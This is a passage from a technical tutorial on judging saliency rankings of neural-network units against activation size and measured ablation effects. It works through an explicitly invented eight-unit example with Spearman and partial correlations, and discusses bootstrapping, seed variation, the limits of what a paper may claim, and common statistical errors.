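Accuracy can also hide an effect. GPT-2 got 99.5% of Huang's copying problems right and none of the arithmetic problems. No ablation could lower the arithmetic score, and a head could matter a good deal for copying without changing many answers. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer. The full analysis, including 1,000 random control sets, took 199 seconds on an Apple M5 processor without a graphics card, so even the ablation steps take little compute for a small model.

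### Eight invented units

The following numbers are invented. The units belong to one layer, the baseline is zero, and each unit's outgoing direction has length 1, so the edit length for a unit equals its activation.

| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Product | Measured ablation effect | Effect per unit of activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.017 |
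| 3 | 8 | 0.30 | 2.40 | 2.10 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The activation ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, and the saliency ranking is 3, 5, 1, 7, 6, 2, 4, 8. The squared differences between each unit's two ranks add up to 52, so Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6·52/(8·63) = 0.38. The same calculation gives the other coefficients:

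| Comparison | Sum of squared rank differences | Spearman's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Product with activation | 52 | 0.38 |
| Effect with activation | 78 | 0.07 |
| Effect with product | 8 | 0.90 |
| Effect per unit of activation with gradient | 6 | 0.93 |

The two rankings differ, and the product predicts the effects much better than activation does. Its largest error is for unit 1, where it predicts an effect of 1.00 but the measured effect is 0.30. Unit 1 has the largest activation, so the first-order estimate extrapolates furthest there.

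A real analysis would shuffle the gradients at random, but with only eight units we can move every gradient one place along the list, then two places, and so on. Across the seven shuffled versions, the correlation between product and activation ranges from 0.50 to 0.90. The real correlation is lower, at 0.38, because the strongly active units in this example tend to have small gradients. The correlation between the shuffled products and the measured effects ranges from −0.51 to 0.45, compared with 0.90 for the real products. This second comparison is more useful because it shows that the effects depend on which gradient belongs to which unit.

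### Partial correlation

The product contains the activation, so activation alone could be responsible for some of the product's correlation with the effect. Partial correlation removes that part. It fits one straight line to predict the units' effect ranks from their activation ranks, and another to predict their product ranks from the same activation ranks. Each unit then has two residuals, its actual ranks minus the predicted ones. The partial correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of residuals.

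Unit 5 ranks fifth by activation. For that rank, the lines predict a rank of 4.54 by effect and 4.69 by product. The unit ranks second by both, so its residuals are −2.54 and −2.69. It therefore ranks higher than the lines predict on both measures, by nearly the same amount.

There is no need to calculate the residuals, because the three Spearman coefficients give the same answer. With E for effect, S for saliency and A for activation,

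partial correlation = (ρ_ES − ρ_EA·ρ_SA) / √((1 − ρ_EA²)·(1 − ρ_SA²))

For the eight units, the partial correlation is (0.905 − 0.071 × 0.381) / √(0.995 × 0.855) = 0.95. Controlling for activation raises the correlation slightly because activation accounts for some of the variation in the products but almost none of the variation in the effects.

The adjustment matters much more if the rankings agree. Suppose saliency correlates with activation at 0.95 and with the effects at 0.90. If activation also correlates with the effects at 0.90, the partial correlation is 0.33, so the gradient adds some accurate information. If activation instead correlates with the effects at 0.95, the partial correlation is −0.03 and the gradient adds nothing. The correlation between saliency and effect is 0.90 in both cases, so it can't be used alone to determine whether the gradient adds information.

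*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) applied this method to attribution rankings. It compared how two image models rank regions of an image, controlling for a third model's ranking, and found partial correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

#### Checking with units of similar size

Partial correlation removes only a straight-line relation between ranks, so comparing individual units with similar activations is also useful. In the example, the closest match is between unit 4, with an activation of 5, and unit 5, with an activation of 4. Unit 5 has the smaller activation but about seven times the effect, as its larger gradient predicts. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* uses a related method for unusually large activations. It predicts a property from activation size across the other channels and checks whether the massive activation's value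 for that property is above the prediction.

The arbitrary scales of ReLU units can by themselves produce a correlation like the 0.93 between gradient and effect per unit of activation. Dividing both the gradient and the effect by the appropriate lengths removes this problem, but every direction here already has length 1, so no division is needed. The coefficient is still 0.90 after also controlling for activation.

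#### Eight units prove nothing

These numbers are invented, so they can't support any conclusion about a real network. Eight measured units would hardly be better, because a single unit can change the correlations a lot. Leaving out unit 8, the least active, lowers the correlation between product and activation from 0.38 to 0.07, and the correlation between effect and activation from 0.07 to −0.39. The correlation between effect and product stays high, at 0.86.

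Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables. The correlations that were significant by chance had magnitudes of roughly 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 data points and 0.2 to 0.25 with 100, so a large coefficient from a small sample is weak evidence of a real relationship.

### Uncertainty over inputs and seeds

A ranking from one set of prompts may not hold for another set from the same source. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that even exact intervention effects vary widely from input to input in GPT-2, and that gradient estimates add further noise. They measured the resulting instability with the bootstrap, drawing 100 new datasets at random from the original, allowing repeats, and rerunning the whole analysis on each.

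Two rankings should be compared by bootstrapping the difference between their correlations with the measured effects. That difference is 0.83 in the eight-unit example. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against testing each correlation separately, because one can be significant and the other not even when they are almost equal. The resampling should draw whole inputs, because a thousand units measured on 50 prompts provide 50,000 numbers but only 50 independent prompts. It should also be done separately within the selection and test sets, since otherwise copies of the same prompt could end up in both.

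A simpler check is to divide a large dataset into parts and see whether the top of the ranking stays the same across them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, found a circuit from each, and measured the overlap between each pair of circuits. It analysed each sentence template separately because different templates activated different circuits.

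The random seeds to vary are those for the data split, the shuffles, the control sets and, for SAE latents, the autoencoder's training. Retraining the autoencoder also requires matching the new latents to the old ones and measuring both at the same tokens. Noël trained six autoencoders from the same starting weights, with different training choices. Measuring each latent where each autoencoder was most active made 7.6% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B look like differences between autoencoders on particular latents. Measuring at shared tokens reduced this to about zero.

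### What a paper may claim

The comparison of rankings and the ablation results together give four possible outcomes:

| Rankings | Ablation results | A paper may claim | It may not claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | The gradient adds nothing among units of equal size | Activation size gives nearly the same list and predicts the effects as well | That the gradient found the important units |
| Agree | The gradient predicts effects among units of equal size | Activation size sets most of the order, and the gradient improves it | That the whole ranking reflects the gradient |
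| Differ | Saliency predicts effects better than activation does | For this layer, output and type of ablation, the gradient helps to find units with larger effects | That these units are specific to the task or explain how the model performs it |
| Differ | Saliency predicts effects no better | The score gives a different ranking, with no evidence that it is a better one | That the score reveals important units that activation size misses |

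If the eight units were real and a large enough sample, they would belong in the third row. Noisy gradients or a saturated output can produce the outcome in the fourth row, in which case the researcher should rank the units by their measured effects if possible.

No fixed coefficient separates agreement from disagreement. A researcher who wants a top-50 list can decide, before looking at the results, how many units the two lists must share. Concluding "adds nothing" or "no better" also requires a narrow interval. If the interval for the partial correlation runs from −0.3 to 0.5, the gradient may still help, and the researcher should test more units or inputs. As Makin and Orban de Xivry point out, a non-significant result doesn't show there is no effect.

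The limit on the third row matters because a large effect is easy to mistake for a specific one. Huang ranks causal claims by strength: correlation, decodability (whether a probe can read the information from the activations), intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. The top five heads on the copying task had an average effect of 0.412 on held-out examples, in natural-log units, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. This is good evidence of an intervention effect. The heads affected copying by 0.139 more than arithmetic, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.078), and it shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274) in a larger run with 500 examples per task. Huang therefore doesn't claim that the heads are specific to copying in GPT-2.

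*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) likewise recommends that papers state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternative explanations remain open. The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which standard statistical analysis showed apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon.

### Common errors

Combining units from different layers can make activation look like a good predictor of effect even when it predicts poorly within each layer. Suppose a second layer contains copies of the eight units with activations and effects 100 times as large. The correlation between activation and effect is still only 0.07 within each layer, but it is 0.77 across all 16 units because every unit in the second layer has both a larger activation and a larger effect than every unit in the first. Combining different kinds of prompts causes a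 similar problem, which is why Guo and colleagues grouped theirs by answer and length.

Choosing units and testing them on the same inputs exaggerates their effects. If 1,000 units have no true effect and each is measured with a typical random error of 0.1, the 50 with the highest measurements will average about 0.2 on those inputs and about zero on new ones. Selecting by gradient score instead of measured effect reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a unit's gradient and effect can both be unusually large on the same few prompts. Held-out inputs give a fair estimate only for similar prompts, so a claim about a general ability also needs tests on prompts with different wording.

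Another error is to compare the selected units only with random ones, which usually have smaller activations. The comparison should also include the most active units, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Huang's controls match the heads by layer but not by output size, so larger edits could explain part of the difference.

Accounting for size can reverse a result. Noël compared the rarest latents of a trained autoencoder with equally rare latents of an untrained one. The trained latents typically had 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones, but 1.69 times the effect per unit of edit length. Both differences were statistically significant.
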